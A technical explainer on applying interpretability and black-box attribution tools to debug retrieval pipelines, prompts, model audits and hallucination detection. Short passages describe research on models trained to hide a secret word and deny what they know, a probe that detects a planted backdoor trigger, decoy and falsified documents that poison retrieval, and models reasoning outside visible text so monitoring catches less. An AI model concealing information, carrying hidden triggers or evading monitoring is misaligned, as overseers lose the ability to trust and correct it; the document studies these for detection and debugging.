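# Using interpretability tools to debug retrieval, tune prompts, audit models and verify training data

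## What interpretability tools read and what the four tasks ask of them

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what a model computes between its input and its output. A large language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Interpretability tools read or change these activations. They are white-box tools because they require access to the model's activations or weights (the numbers that training sets), whereas black-box tools need only the model's input and output text.

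Much of the research on these tools aims at AI safety, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the step from understanding a model to making it safer as largely untested. Four practical tasks offer a narrower test of the tools: debugging a retrieval system, working out what a prompt does, auditing a model for unwanted behaviour, and checking training data.

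Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. Suppose a shop's AI assistant retrieves the current returns policy, which allows 14 days, but tells a customer that the limit is 30. The model may have used its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, or taken the number from another passage. These errors need different fixes, but you can't tell from the answer alone which one occurred.

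A single line can make a prompt worse. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing text that comes before every conversation with the coding tool. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After complaints about quality, which had other causes too, engineers tested the effect of each line by removing it and running a wider set of evaluations, which didn't require looking inside the model. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two Claude models, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, and the company withdrew the line on 20 April.

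Hidden habits are harder to find. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) studies models that other researchers had trained to conceal information. Twenty versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT each steered users towards guessing a secret word without stating it. Other versions answered as though the user were a particular gender, but denied knowing it when asked.

Early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish or Arabic to prompts written entirely in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) traced this to malformed training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not.

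The investigator starts each of these tasks knowing different things, so a tool that suits one task can be nearly useless for another. An engineer debugging retrieval has one bad answer and wants to know whether it came from the retrieved passages or from the model's parametric knowledge. Someone fixing a faulty prompt has a short list of possible causes and can easily test them by deleting each in turn. An auditor may not have anything specific to look for. Someone verifying training data can see the behaviour but has to find its cause among millions of examples.

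### From tokens to an answer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer begins by looking up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total that every later layer reads from and adds to. Each layer makes two additions, one from its attention heads and one from its feed-forward layer. Written out for layer ℓ, and leaving aside a rescaling step, the residual stream is

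$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{FF}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and the sum runs over everything that the layers have written so far. Because the components only add, an investigator can in principle ask how much each one contributed to the result. Much of interpretability rests on this.

Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token a head computes three smaller vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of the current and earlier tokens, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one:

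$$a_{t,t'} = \text{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the current position, $t'$ is a position it can attend to, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the current token's residual stream.

A feed-forward layer processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector to a much greater width, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to the original width: $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. Researchers have found that factual recall often happens in these layers.

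After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix, $W_U$, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one.

In the returns example, the two explanations correspond to two routes through the model. An attention head at the point where the number is due could copy "14" from the passage, and feed-forward layers could write "30" from parametric knowledge. Both would add to the same residual stream, and the model would favor the number whose final score was raised more. This account is useful but oversimplified. Barez and colleagues warn that transformers often hold the same information in many places, so a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism. A model with 40 layers that processes 500 tokens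 also produces 20,000 residual-stream activations, each with thousands of entries, and somebody has to decide which to examine.

### What each tool takes in and gives back

The logit lens is the simplest tool. It applies the output matrix to a middle-layer activation as if that layer were the last, $\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$, and returns a ranked list of tokens. Repeating this at every layer shows roughly where the model forms its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a twelve-layer model processing the sequence A B C A B, in which C might enter the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and rank first only at the end. Its weakness is that middle layers may store information in a format that the output matrix isn't suited to decode.

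Several newer lenses try to correct this. The tuned lens learns a translation for each layer. The Jacobian lens measures how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, averaged over many prompts and positions. It then decodes the activation through that average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the Jacobian lens by grouping similar activations and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readouts, though they present the result as preliminary. These lenses all return single tokens, which is awkward when a concept takes several tokens to write.

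A probe is a small classifier. Its maker collects activations from examples with and without some property, then fits a formula such as $\hat y = g(W h + b)$ to separate them. The trained probe takes an activation $h$ and returns a score $\hat y$. It needs labelled examples, so it can only look for something its maker has thought of. A flexible enough probe can also succeed by fitting noise. One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much better it does with real labels.

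Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) require no labels to train. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions, usually several times as many as the activation has entries, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. An encoder turns the activation $h$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, and a decoder $D$ turns the list back into an approximate activation. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\right]$$

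The first term measures how badly the copy matches the original. The second, the sparsity penalty, adds up the sizes of all the feature strengths, so minimizing the total leaves most of them at zero. The number λ controls the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Because the penalty also weakens features that should be active, some versions drop it and keep only the *k* largest strengths, with *k* commonly between 32 and 150.

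The features in an SAE's dictionary start out unlabeled. A person or a language model labels each one by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and guessing the concept, so the label is a hypothesis. Researchers have published trained SAEs for a few open models, including Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B, so users of those models don't have to train their own.

Steering changes a model's computation as it runs. A common method is to take the average activation over examples of a wanted behaviour, subtract the average over examples of the unwanted one, and add the difference, $v$, to the residual stream, $h$. This gives $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, where α sets the strength. The output is the model's own answer, altered by the added vector.

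Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) give their results in sentences. An oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. Its prompt holds a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, and the software adds the activations at the placeholders. Karvonen and colleagues rescale each one to the size of the vector already there:

$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

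The oracle then answers the question in words. One oracle was trained on about a million examples, which took 10 hours of GPU time for an eight-billion-parameter model. It was then applied to fine-tuned (further trained) versions of the same model without retraining the oracle. A blank answer from an oracle is weak evidence that the activation lacks the information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle puts into words.

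An NLA describes an activation in text and does not take a question as input. One model writes the description, and a second reconstructs the activation from it. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction closely matches the original. The descriptions can contain false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read them for recurring themes.

| Tool | Goes in | Comes out | Access | Work beforehand |
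|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | One activation | Ranked list of tokens | Read activations; output matrix | None |
| Probe | One activation | Score for one property | Read activations | Labelled examples |
| SAE | One activation | A few features with strengths | Read activations | Train or download a dictionary; label it |
| Steering | A vector and a strength | A changed answer | Change activations during a run | Contrasting examples |
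| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer in words | Read activations; weights for training | Fine-tune a copy of the model |
| NLA | One activation | A description in words | Read activations; weights for training | Train two models together |

The level of access, listed in the table's access column, often determines which tool to use. Customers of a closed model usually get only text, so they can't use any of the six tools on it. They could study an open-weight model instead, but Barez and colleagues caution that detailed findings may not apply to other models. A company that runs an open-weight model itself can use every tool in the table. Usually only the model's developer also has its training data.

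### Reading and intervening

All of these tools except steering read activations. Reading shows that a property of the text correlates with a pattern in the activations, but not that the model uses the pattern. For example, a probe might detect with high accuracy that the returns passage contains the number 14, while the later layers ignore that information and the model answers 30. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about probes in general, and describes reverse engineering as breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and then testing it.

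Testing means changing something and running the model again. One way is to delete the direction $w$ that a probe has found,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

and see whether behaviour changes. Another is to copy part of an activation from one run into a different run and see whether the answer follows it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a variant with their NLA. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break pointed to "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. They rewrote the description so that it referred to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. It then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though the steering succeeded only about half the time.

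If a deletion doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may hold the same information somewhere else. If behaviour does change, the edit may have disturbed several things at once, so the result is evidence of influence but doesn't explain the mechanism.

An intervention can be as simple as editing the prompt. Removing a line from Claude Code's system prompt was a causal experiment that required access only to the prompt. Another experiment tested whether the word "vodka" in a prompt had caused one of the Russian replies. The researchers replaced it with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. A counterfactual edit like this changes one part of the input and reruns the model to show whether that part affects the output. Only an internal intervention can test what happens between input and output, but many debugging jobs don't require that information.

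### When an internal tool earns its place

In practical work, an interpretability tool should be used only if it beats the best black-box method with similar resources. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes a change of direction at Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) similarly advise trying simple methods first and adding complexity "only once baselines have failed". Their simple methods include some white-box ones, such as probes and steering, so the standard here is stricter than theirs.

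On the secret-word models, Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. Because that tool was weak, the comparison with the best black-box method matters more. That method had the model continue a user message that began with words like "The secret is", and the oracle did at least as well on two of the three kinds of secret.

A tool that describes activations in words may in effect reconstruct the prompt from them and then reason from the prompt. Barez and colleagues report that this failure is common in existing tools of this kind. The output looks like a finding about the model's internals, but anyone who had read the prompt could have written it.

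A comparison of tools has to count labelling, training, tuning and people's time, as well as the computation for each use. This sometimes favours the internal tool. A probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway, so it adds very little computation to each answer, whereas a second language model that reads every transcript adds a lot. A probe that only matches the second model's performance still passes, because a black-box check limited to the probe's resources would perform much worse.

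The baseline may also get weaker. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and expects reading a model's text to catch fewer problems as this continues. The team builds white-box tools and so may have an interest in this forecast, but the measured improvement is a fair reason to repeat these comparisons with each generation of models.

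### Scores and base rates

Many of the tools are used as detectors. They score each answer or document, and a person decides what to do with the high-scoring ones. Papers usually report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Barez and colleagues cite a probe by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) that detected when a model's hidden trigger was active with an AUROC above 0.99. Other researchers had planted that trigger, and the activations with and without it were so far apart that many different probes would have worked.

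AUROC averages over every possible threshold, and a working system has to pick one. Three numbers then decide how useful the flags are: the base rate $b$ (how common real cases are), the recall $r$ (the share of real cases that the detector catches) and the false positive rate $f$ (the share of harmless cases that it flags). Precision, the share of flags that are right, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

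If 2% of 10,000 answers from the shop's assistant contradict their passage, 200 answers are bad and 9,800 are good. A detector with 90% recall catches 180 of the bad ones. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, it adds 490 false alarms. Of the 670 flags, 180 are correct, or about 27%.

The same detector would have a precision of about 95% on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad answers. Its AUROC would be the same in both settings because AUROC does not depend on the base rate. AUROC also does not specify performance at a particular threshold. A detector with this recall and false positive rate could have an AUROC anywhere from about 0.86 to above 0.99. For half of its flags to be right at a 2% base rate and 90% recall, the detector's false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.8%.

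Whether 27% is good enough depends on how the shop uses the flags. If the software blocks every flagged answer, it suppresses 490 correct answers to stop 180 wrong ones. The detector looks much more useful if a person reviews the flags, because the 670 flagged answers include 180 wrong ones, while 670 answers picked at random would include about 13. When the problem is rarer, a smaller share of the flags is right. At one case in 10,000, which may still be more common than some of the behaviours that auditors look for, fewer than one in 500 of this detector's flags would be right.

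## Finding which stage of a retrieval pipeline failed

When the shop's assistant gives the returns limit as 30 days instead of 14, an engineer can usually narrow down the cause without access to activations by asking the same question four times, with different text in the prompt each time.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) divide a retrieval system into indexing (splitting documents into passages and storing them), preparing the query, searching, choosing what goes into the prompt, and the control logic that determines which steps run. They point out that a mistake in preparing the query leaves no trace. If the software rewrites "Can I send these shoes back?" badly, the only symptom is a worse answer. A good first step is therefore to save the query as the retriever received it, the passages it returned and their order in the prompt.

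### The four runs

1. Ask the question with no passages. The answer then comes from parametric knowledge.
2. Ask it with the retrieved passages, exactly as the live system presented them.
3. Ask it with a passage that holds the correct answer. A person should read this passage first, because it could contain the number 14 without establishing that 14 days is the returns limit.
4. Ask it with an irrelevant passage of similar length, such as the shop's parking rules.

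| What went wrong | No passages | Retrieved passages | Passage with the answer | Irrelevant passage | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The retriever missed | Any answer | Wrong, or declines | 14 | Often the same as with the retrieved passages | No retrieved passage gives the current limit |
| The model ignored the passage | Any answer | Wrong, or declines | Wrong, or declines | Any answer | The wrong answer differs from the one with no passages |
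| Memory overrode the passage | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30, or declines | After an edit from 14 to 21 in the good passage, the answer is still 30 |
| The model obeyed a bad passage | Not 30 | 30 | 14 | Not 30 | After an edit from 30 to 45 in the bad passage, the answer is 45 |

If the model remembers a 30-day limit and an outdated passage also gives 30, the four runs can't show which source the answer came from. If the edit in the last column changes the answer to 45, the model was copying from the passage. A good passage may also work alone but fail among the other retrieved passages. In that case, something else in the prompt is interfering, and the engineer needs to score the passages individually.

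The run with the irrelevant passage helps interpret the other runs. If the model declines to answer in that run, a refusal with the retrieved passages isn't evidence that it lacks the knowledge. If it answers from memory instead, a correct answer with the retrieved passages doesn't prove that retrieval worked.

### A system that did better without retrieval

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) reports three of the four runs on a small system that used Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, and put three retrieved passages in each prompt. The test set had 49 questions, 12 of them repeats, and each condition had 147 trials. The model was right in 77.6% of trials with the retrieved passages and 83.7% with no passages. When given three true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer in all 147 trials, so its accuracy was 0%.

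The model answered eight questions correctly from memory but failed to answer them correctly when given retrieved passages. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered the San Francisco 49ers without passages and "Not enough information" with them. The retriever had failed to find the right passages for these eight questions. The prompt told the model to answer only from the context, and the run with irrelevant passages showed that it did so even when it could answer correctly from memory, which explains why retrieval misses did so much harm.

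Fasolino reports a flaw in the comparison. "Answer only from the context" makes no sense without a context, so the run without passages used an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge. The six-point gap therefore reflects both the passages and the change of instruction. Fasolino argues that the direction of the result doesn't depend on the size of the gap. That seems too confident, since the gap is only nine runs and a more permissive instruction might have recovered some of the eight lost questions. An engineer can avoid the problem by using one permissive instruction in all four runs, then using the live system's instruction to repeat the three runs that include passages.

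Fasolino also planted false facts in the retrieved passages to test directly whether the model follows false information in them. Among runs that were correct with unaltered passages, the failure rate was 35.7% with one altered passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. But the failures were often refusals. With all three passages altered, the model repeated a planted falsehood in 15.2% of runs and declined to answer in 62.9%. These figures overlap because more than half of the answers that repeated a falsehood also declined to commit. Correctness, refusal and copying therefore need separate scores.

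An earlier version of the experiment had a faulty baseline. A rounding formula could never return zero, so the condition meant to have no corrupted passages contained one. In the new version, the software checks that the two prompts are identical before generating the baseline answers. Even with identical prompts, the two answers matched word for word only 88.4% of the time, although correctness differed in only one of 147 pairs. Someone debugging a single answer should therefore run each condition several times.

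### When the passage holds the answer

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) includes a run with a passage known to contain the answer, which Fasolino's study lacks, but no run with an irrelevant passage. For 756 questions, Pandey found a passage containing the answer and placed it first in the results. Pandey also separated the questions each model could answer without retrieval from those it couldn't.

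On questions that Qwen2.5-7B couldn't answer without retrieval, its accuracy was 14.6% with the passage containing the answer and 8.0% with ordinary dense retrieval. On questions it could already answer, its accuracy was 58.4% with that passage and 48.8% with ordinary retrieval. Pandey concludes that the main bottleneck for small models is using the passages rather than finding them.

Those figures exaggerate both the gains and the losses. Pandey grouped the questions by whether the model answered them correctly without passages, so its starting accuracy is 0% in one group and 100% in the other. A lucky guess in the first run will therefore tend to look like knowledge that retrieval destroyed. The average across both groups, weighted by their size, is more reliable. By that measure, ordinary retrieval lowered the model's accuracy by about 3 points and the answer-bearing passage raised it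 by about 4.

Some of the apparent failures also came from the scoring, which required an exact match. Accepting wordy and partly matching answers would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. Pandey chose the passages by searching for the answer's text, so some may mention the answer only in passing, and a model that fails on one of those hasn't necessarily ignored anything.

A strict instruction doesn't explain why adding passages lowered the score, at least for the 3-billion-parameter model tested. On a 200-question pilot, the model scored 19.5% with no passages. With passages, it scored 12.0% when told to answer from the context and 12.5% when told to use the context only if it helped.

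The rates for small models shouldn't be applied to large ones. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025), Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues gave GPT-4o a document with the evidence sentence placed among eight unrelated ones, and it answered 93.6% of questions correctly. Their questions were different and GPT-4o graded its own answers, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Still, when a large model fails with a supposedly good passage, it makes sense to reread the passage before blaming the model.

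### Scoring each passage's contribution

If the retrieved passages contain the answer but the model still gets it wrong, the engineer can measure how much each passage affected the output. Three common methods remove parts of the context and recalculate the probability of the original answer. They need token probabilities but not activations, so they work on any black-box model whose provider supplies those probabilities.

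Leave-one-out removes one source at a time. A source can be a document, a paragraph or a sentence. For question $Q$, context $C$ and original answer $R$, the score of source $s_i$ is

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

A large positive score means the answer became much less likely without that source. *AttriBoT* (2024) notes that the method takes one pass through the model for each source, plus one for the full context. That takes a lot of compute when there are hundreds of sentences.

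Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many sources at once. Each run keeps or drops every source at random with equal probability, and records this as a vector $v_j$ of ones and zeros. The model then gives the probability $p_j$ of the original answer. After $n$ runs, the method fits a simple linear model to the results:

$$\min_{w,b}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} - b - w\cdot v_j\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

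The weights $w$ are the scores of the sources. The formula uses log-odds instead of probability because a straight line fits poorly to values confined between 0 and 1. The final term, the LASSO penalty, pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that an answer usually depends on only a few sources. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which reuses the method, sets λ to 0.01. Because few weights matter, the method can use fewer runs than there are sources. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

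Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried a white-box alternative that adds up the attention paid to each source across all heads and layers. It performed nearly as well as their black-box method on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. The black-box method was more dependable here, although its 32 runs need far more compute than reading attention weights that the model computes anyway.

ARC-JSD, from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, returns to removing one sentence at a time. Instead of tracking only the probability of the original words, it compares the model's whole distribution over possible next tokens. If $P_t$ is that distribution at answer token $t$ with the full context, and $P_t^{-i}$ is the distribution without sentence $i$, then

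$$\text{score}_i = \sum_t \left[\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P_t \,\|\, M_t) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P_t^{-i} \,\|\, M_t)\right],\qquad M_t = \tfrac12\left(P_t + P_t^{-i}\right)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The bracketed quantity is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which can't exceed log 2, and this limits how much any one token can add to the total. Li and colleagues report an average gain of about 10.7% over earlier methods in picking the sentence labeled in a dataset as supporting the answer. A sentence that supports the answer may not be the one that caused the model to give it, which matters when these scores are used as evidence of where an answer came from.

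Which method takes less compute depends on how many sentences the context has. In one of Li and colleagues' datasets, contexts average about 5 sentences, so ARC-JSD needs around 6 passes, far fewer than ContextCite's 32. In another, contexts average 94 sentences, and ContextCite with 32 passes takes less compute but is less accurate.

Li and colleagues then apply the same comparison inside the model. They remove the top-scoring sentence, decode each attention head and feed-forward layer with the logit lens, and rank these components by how much their output changes. Researchers can study the mechanism this way, but they first have to find the sentence by ordinary removal.

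All three methods can miss an indirect link. Suppose an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence follows from the first, so removing the source passage may barely affect the second while the first stays in place.

### Why redundant passages score near zero

Suppose the shop's assistant had answered correctly, and that passages A and B both gave the 14-day limit. The probabilities below are invented.

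| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "14" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 |
| A only | 0.94 |
| B only | 0.94 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

Leave-one-out gives A and B each a score of log(0.95/0.94), or about 0.01. Removing both gives log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. The answer depended almost entirely on the passages, but anyone looking only at the individual scores would conclude that it came from the model's memory. ARC-JSD has the same weakness because it also removes one sentence at a time.

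ContextCite does better here because a quarter of its random runs drop both passages. Without the LASSO penalty, its linear fit would give each passage a weight of about 2.94, half of the total fall of 5.89 in log-odds. But the fit is poor, because it predicts a fall of 2.94 when only A is removed and the actual fall is 0.19. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding back a few runs to test the fit, which would expose this error. The problem gets worse with more copies, since with five, only one run in 32 drops them all on average.

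Real documents often repeat the same fact. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined long reports with text, tables and charts. In one benchmark, 19.5% of the questions had a required fact restated exactly outside the location marked as correct. When the researchers tested four models on questions whose input included such a copy, between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct with the marked location masked, but became wrong with every known copy masked. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 questions per model, and the researchers had chosen them to contain copies.

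When a copy was present in the same inputs, ContextCite gave the marked block of text about a third of the score it would have received without one. The copies together received roughly the full score.

The remedy is to remove equivalent passages together. *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* (2024) groups passages with the same meaning and deletes one group at a time. Yuan and colleagues automated this with a model that looks for copies of a fact and checks each candidate. Their method closed 78% of the gap between masking one location and masking every annotated copy. A simpler method, masking every block that contained the key number or phrase, removed the answer at least as well but covered three times the area. Removing the group shows whether the answer depended on the fact, but not which copy the model used.

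Redundancy can also make the retriever appear to have missed a fact it found. For questions where another page repeated the fact, checking only for the marked page understated by 13 to 24 percentage points how often the top result contained it. The engineer should check whether any retrieved passage establishes the fact.

The Shapley value also handles overlap, by averaging a passage's effect over all combinations of the others. In the example, adding A raises the log-probability by 2.93 when B is absent and 0.01 when B is present, so A scores 1.47. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, estimated these values for prompts of ten passages and compared them with the retriever's ranking. Depending on the models and dataset, the retriever's top choice fell outside the three most influential passages for 16.0% to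 77.5% of questions. Such a mismatch isn't always a failure, since the model may have been right to rely on a better passage that the retriever ranked lower.

### Looking inside the retriever

Once the four runs suggest that the retriever failed, white-box tools become more practical. A dense retriever turns the question and each passage into vectors, called embeddings, and ranks passages by how similar their vectors are to the question's. A team that runs its own retriever can inspect these vectors even if a closed model writes the answers.

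Fayyaz and colleagues used a tool called DecompX to split each embedding into contributions from individual tokens. This breaks the similarity score into a grid with one entry for each pairing of a question token with a passage token. After studying 60 failures, they suspected that retrievers prioritized matching names over finding answers. In one case, "esteban gomez" in the question failed to match "estevao gomes" in the passage.

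They tested these suspicions with pairs of documents edited to differ mainly in one property, using 250 questions per test. The retrievers favoured short documents, evidence near the beginning, exact spellings and repeated names. The researchers then combined these properties in a decoy that named the subject repeatedly but didn't contain the answer. The competing document had the answer in the middle of unrelated text. The eight retrievers chose the document with the answer between 0.4% and 8.0% of the time.

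This test was deliberately adversarial, so it doesn't estimate how often retrieval fails in normal use. One of those retrievers, Dragon RoBERTa, had a recall of 75% within its top ten results on a standard question set, but picked the right document in only 0.8% of the decoy trials. The weakness matters most if someone can add documents to the collection. When the decoy contained a false answer, the retrievers picked the decoy every time, and GPT-4o did worse with it than with no document.

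Randl and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about keyword matching using integrated gradients, which estimates each token's share of the similarity score. The effect varied widely between retrievers. In their PopQA test, 99% of question words appeared among the more influential half of document tokens for DRAGON, but only 30% did for Arctic Embed 2. Engineers should therefore test their own retriever before assuming it has this bias.

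Sparse autoencoders offer a description in concepts instead of tokens. If an SAE rewrites the question's embedding as $\sum_i z_i d_i$ and the passage's as $\sum_j z'_j d_j$, where each $d$ is a dictionary direction, their similarity is approximately

$$q \cdot p \approx \sum_{i,j} z_i\, z'_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

In principle, this shows which features raised the wrong passage's score. The approximation has to be good, though, because a small error can reorder passages with close scores. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) checks both how well retrieval works with the reconstructed embeddings and how closely they match the originals. *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (2024) includes the relationship between questions and documents in the training objective, then edits features to change what the retriever returns. The experiment shows that editing features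 can control the ranking, but a team would still need to show that it works better than changing the text or the query.

The findings about bias are easier to apply. If the 14-day rule sits in the fifth paragraph of a long policy page, the shop can store it as a separate short passage that begins with the rule and uses customers' words. It can then rerun the failed question to check whether the passage now ranks high enough to reach the prompt. It should also test a wider set of questions, since a change that helps one passage can push another out of the prompt.

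## Detecting answers that the retrieved text does not support

The four runs help once somebody has noticed a bad answer. A shop's assistant may give thousands of answers a day, so the shop also needs a way to pick out the ones worth checking. A detector takes the question, the retrieved passages and the finished answer, and scores how likely the answer is to contradict the passages or add something they don't contain. Researchers call such content a hallucination, even if it is true. An answer that the passages support didn't necessarily come from them, since the model may have recalled it from memory.

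A language model can judge whether the retrieved passage supports an answer, or a team can train a classifier on pairs of passages and answers. Both methods use only the text. White-box detectors check the activations of the model that wrote the answer for signs that it wasn't using the passage.

### Scoring the use of passages and memory

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) detects unsupported answers by measuring both how much the attention heads bring in text from the passage and how much the feed-forward layers recall stored knowledge.

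The external context score compares each answer token with the part of the passage that a given head was attending to. For answer token $n$ and head $h$ in layer $\ell$, the software takes the 10% of passage tokens with the highest attention weights and averages their final-layer activations into a vector $e$. The score is the cosine similarity between $e$ and the answer token's own final-layer activation, $x_n^L$:

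$$E_n^{\ell,h} = \frac{e \cdot x_n^L}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert x_n^L\rVert}$$

The parametric knowledge score measures how far a feed-forward layer shifts the model's prediction. The software applies the logit lens to the residual stream just before the layer and just after it, turns both results into probabilities $q$, and takes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

$$P_n^{\ell} = \text{JSD}\left(q(x_n^{\text{mid},\ell})\,\Vert\, q(x_n^{\ell})\right)$$

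In the returns example, a low $E$ and a high $P$ around the token "30" would point to memory. The detector combines the scores and averages them over the tokens of the answer, $r$:

$$H(r) = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{n\in r}\left[\alpha\sum_{\ell\in F}P_n^{\ell} - \beta\sum_{(\ell,h)\in A}E_n^{\ell,h}\right]$$

$F$ is a set of feed-forward layers whose scores rise with hallucination, and $A$ is a set of "copying heads", which tend to reproduce the tokens they attend to. The weights α and β are positive. Another version uses attention to match each chunk of the answer with a chunk of the passage, then compares the two with a separate embedding model, so part of its signal is ordinary text similarity.

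Sun and colleagues developed their external context and parametric knowledge scores on RAGTruth, a dataset of nearly 18,000 model answers in which people marked the unsupported words. The dataset covers question answering, news summaries and descriptions of structured data. In Llama2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher external context scores on supported answers than on unsupported ones. Later feed-forward layers had higher parametric knowledge scores on unsupported answers.

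To test for causation, the researchers replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes affected the probability of known supported answers more than the same changes to nearby heads and layers did, so the chosen components matter for producing supported answers. But a tenfold increase could disrupt much more than recall, so the test doesn't show that the components' normal activity causes hallucinations. In a gentler intervention, the researchers strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward layers only at tokens with high hallucination scores. GPT-4o tended to rate the resulting answers as more truthful.

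When Llama2-7B hallucinated, its attention heads had still attended to the relevant part of the passage in 77.5% of cases, as judged by GPT-4o. Strong attention on "14 days" therefore doesn't show that the model used it.

Most of the detection accuracy comes from the passage score. For Llama3-8B on RAGTruth, the passage score alone reached an AUROC of 0.734, compared with 0.610 for the memory score alone and 0.752 for the two combined. The number of feed-forward layers selected also varies widely between models. The token-level version used ten layers for Llama2-7B and thirty of the 32 in Llama3-8B, which is hard to reconcile with a small group of specialised memory layers.

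### Searching an SAE for warning signs

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGLens. This method searches a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for features that separate supported answers from unsupported ones, rather than measuring something chosen in advance.

1. Run a model on the question, passages and answer, and encode each answer token's activation with the SAE. For Llama2-7B this gives about 131,000 features per token.
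2. For each feature $k$, keep only its highest value anywhere in the answer, $\bar z_k = \max_t z_{t,k}$.
3. Rank the features by mutual information with the human labels, which measures how much a feature's value reduces uncertainty about the label. Keep the top 1,000.
4. Fit a generalised additive model, which learns a separate curve $f_j$ for each feature and adds up the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} f_j(\bar z_j)$$

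Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer contains a hallucination.

Taking the maximum suits the problem because one invented number can spoil a long answer, and an average would dilute it. Suppose a feature fires on one token in 10,000 in supported answers and three in 10,000 in unsupported ones. In a 200-token answer, it has about a 2% chance of appearing at least once in the supported case and 6% in the unsupported case. For features this rare, Xiong and colleagues show that the mutual information is approximately

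$$I(\bar z; y) \approx \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{2\ln 2}\cdot\frac{T(\Delta p)^2}{\bar p}$$

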